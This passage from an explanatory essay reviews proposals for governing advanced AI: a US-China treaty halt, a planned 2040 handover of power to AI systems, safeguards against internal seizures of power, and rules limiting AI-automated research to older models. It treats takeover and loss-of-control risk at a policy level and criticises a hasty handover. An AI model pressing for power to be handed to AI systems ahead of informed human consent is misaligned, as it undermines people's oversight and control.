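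The proposed halt has a clearer procedure. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could change its limits. But the people judging whether superintelligence had become safe would have had little experience with more advanced AI. For a shared project, Forethought proposes making the first arrangement temporary and renegotiating it after a set number of years, as countries did with the satellite organisation Intelsat. That works only if the project hasn't already made one member strong enough to refuse to renegotiate.

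*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends detailed plans for responding to an internal seizure of power, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. That team could warn careful leaders, but it couldn't stop reckless ones unless it had the power to halt the work.

The handover in 2040 is the hardest decision to reverse. A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise Plan A thinks the handover is far too abrupt. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and the handover follows a year later. Most citizens could not understand the change in that time, let alone consent to it. The consultant would prefer a much slower process, with each country's citizens deciding how much influence to give AI. He also fears that a date in the title will make a rapid handover look like the cautious option.

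Alexander's account is more flexible than the title. He says that after the handover, the systems should wait until 2100 to build superintelligence if they need that long to be sure it is safe. Rodriguez and Cox say the pause before the handover could also continue indefinitely. But a longer pause gives the deal more time to collapse, so consent conflicts with stability. Countries could ease this conflict by giving AI one power at a time, starting with those they could take back.

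### Does the plan start with the wrong problem?

The same consultant thinks Plan A takes rivalry between the United States and China too much for granted. He expects leaders in both countries to fear AI's domestic effects well before superintelligence arrives. Republicans already fear censorship by technology companies, Democrats fear powerful entrepreneurs, and Chinese leaders fear anything that helps their citizens organise. These fears might lead both countries to slow development. He worries that constant talk of a race could help cause one, and that leaders could use a treaty imposed from above to consolidate power at home.

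He also doubts that takeoff will be sharp. AI's test results have improved much faster than its effects on the world have grown, and he thinks this gap could continue. He expects that in 10 to 20 years, control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese armed forces does now. If he is right, countries have more time, and a deal that puts most of the world's new computers within range of enemy missiles looks excessive.

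Kokotajlo replied that he sympathized with the criticisms in general but not with the charge that his team had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. He pointed to his forecasting record and argued that AI's growing use in AI research is a real-world effect, probably the most important one. METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic supports him on that point, but the estimate doesn't show how quickly faster research would lead to economic or military power, which is the larger part of the disagreement.

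The two sides have moved closer on where to begin. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Hamamoto describes several ways to do this that Kokotajlo's group suggested in August. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would tighten automatically as progress accelerated. The newest models would be 2.8 times as capable as the permitted ones if capability doubled every six months, and eight times as capable if it doubled every three.

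Kokotajlo argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn a lot from American models. Scher and colleagues are less hopeful, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That could be long enough to open negotiations but probably not to build a verification system, so engineers would need to develop the devices for it before the pause. China may at least be willing to talk. By September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).
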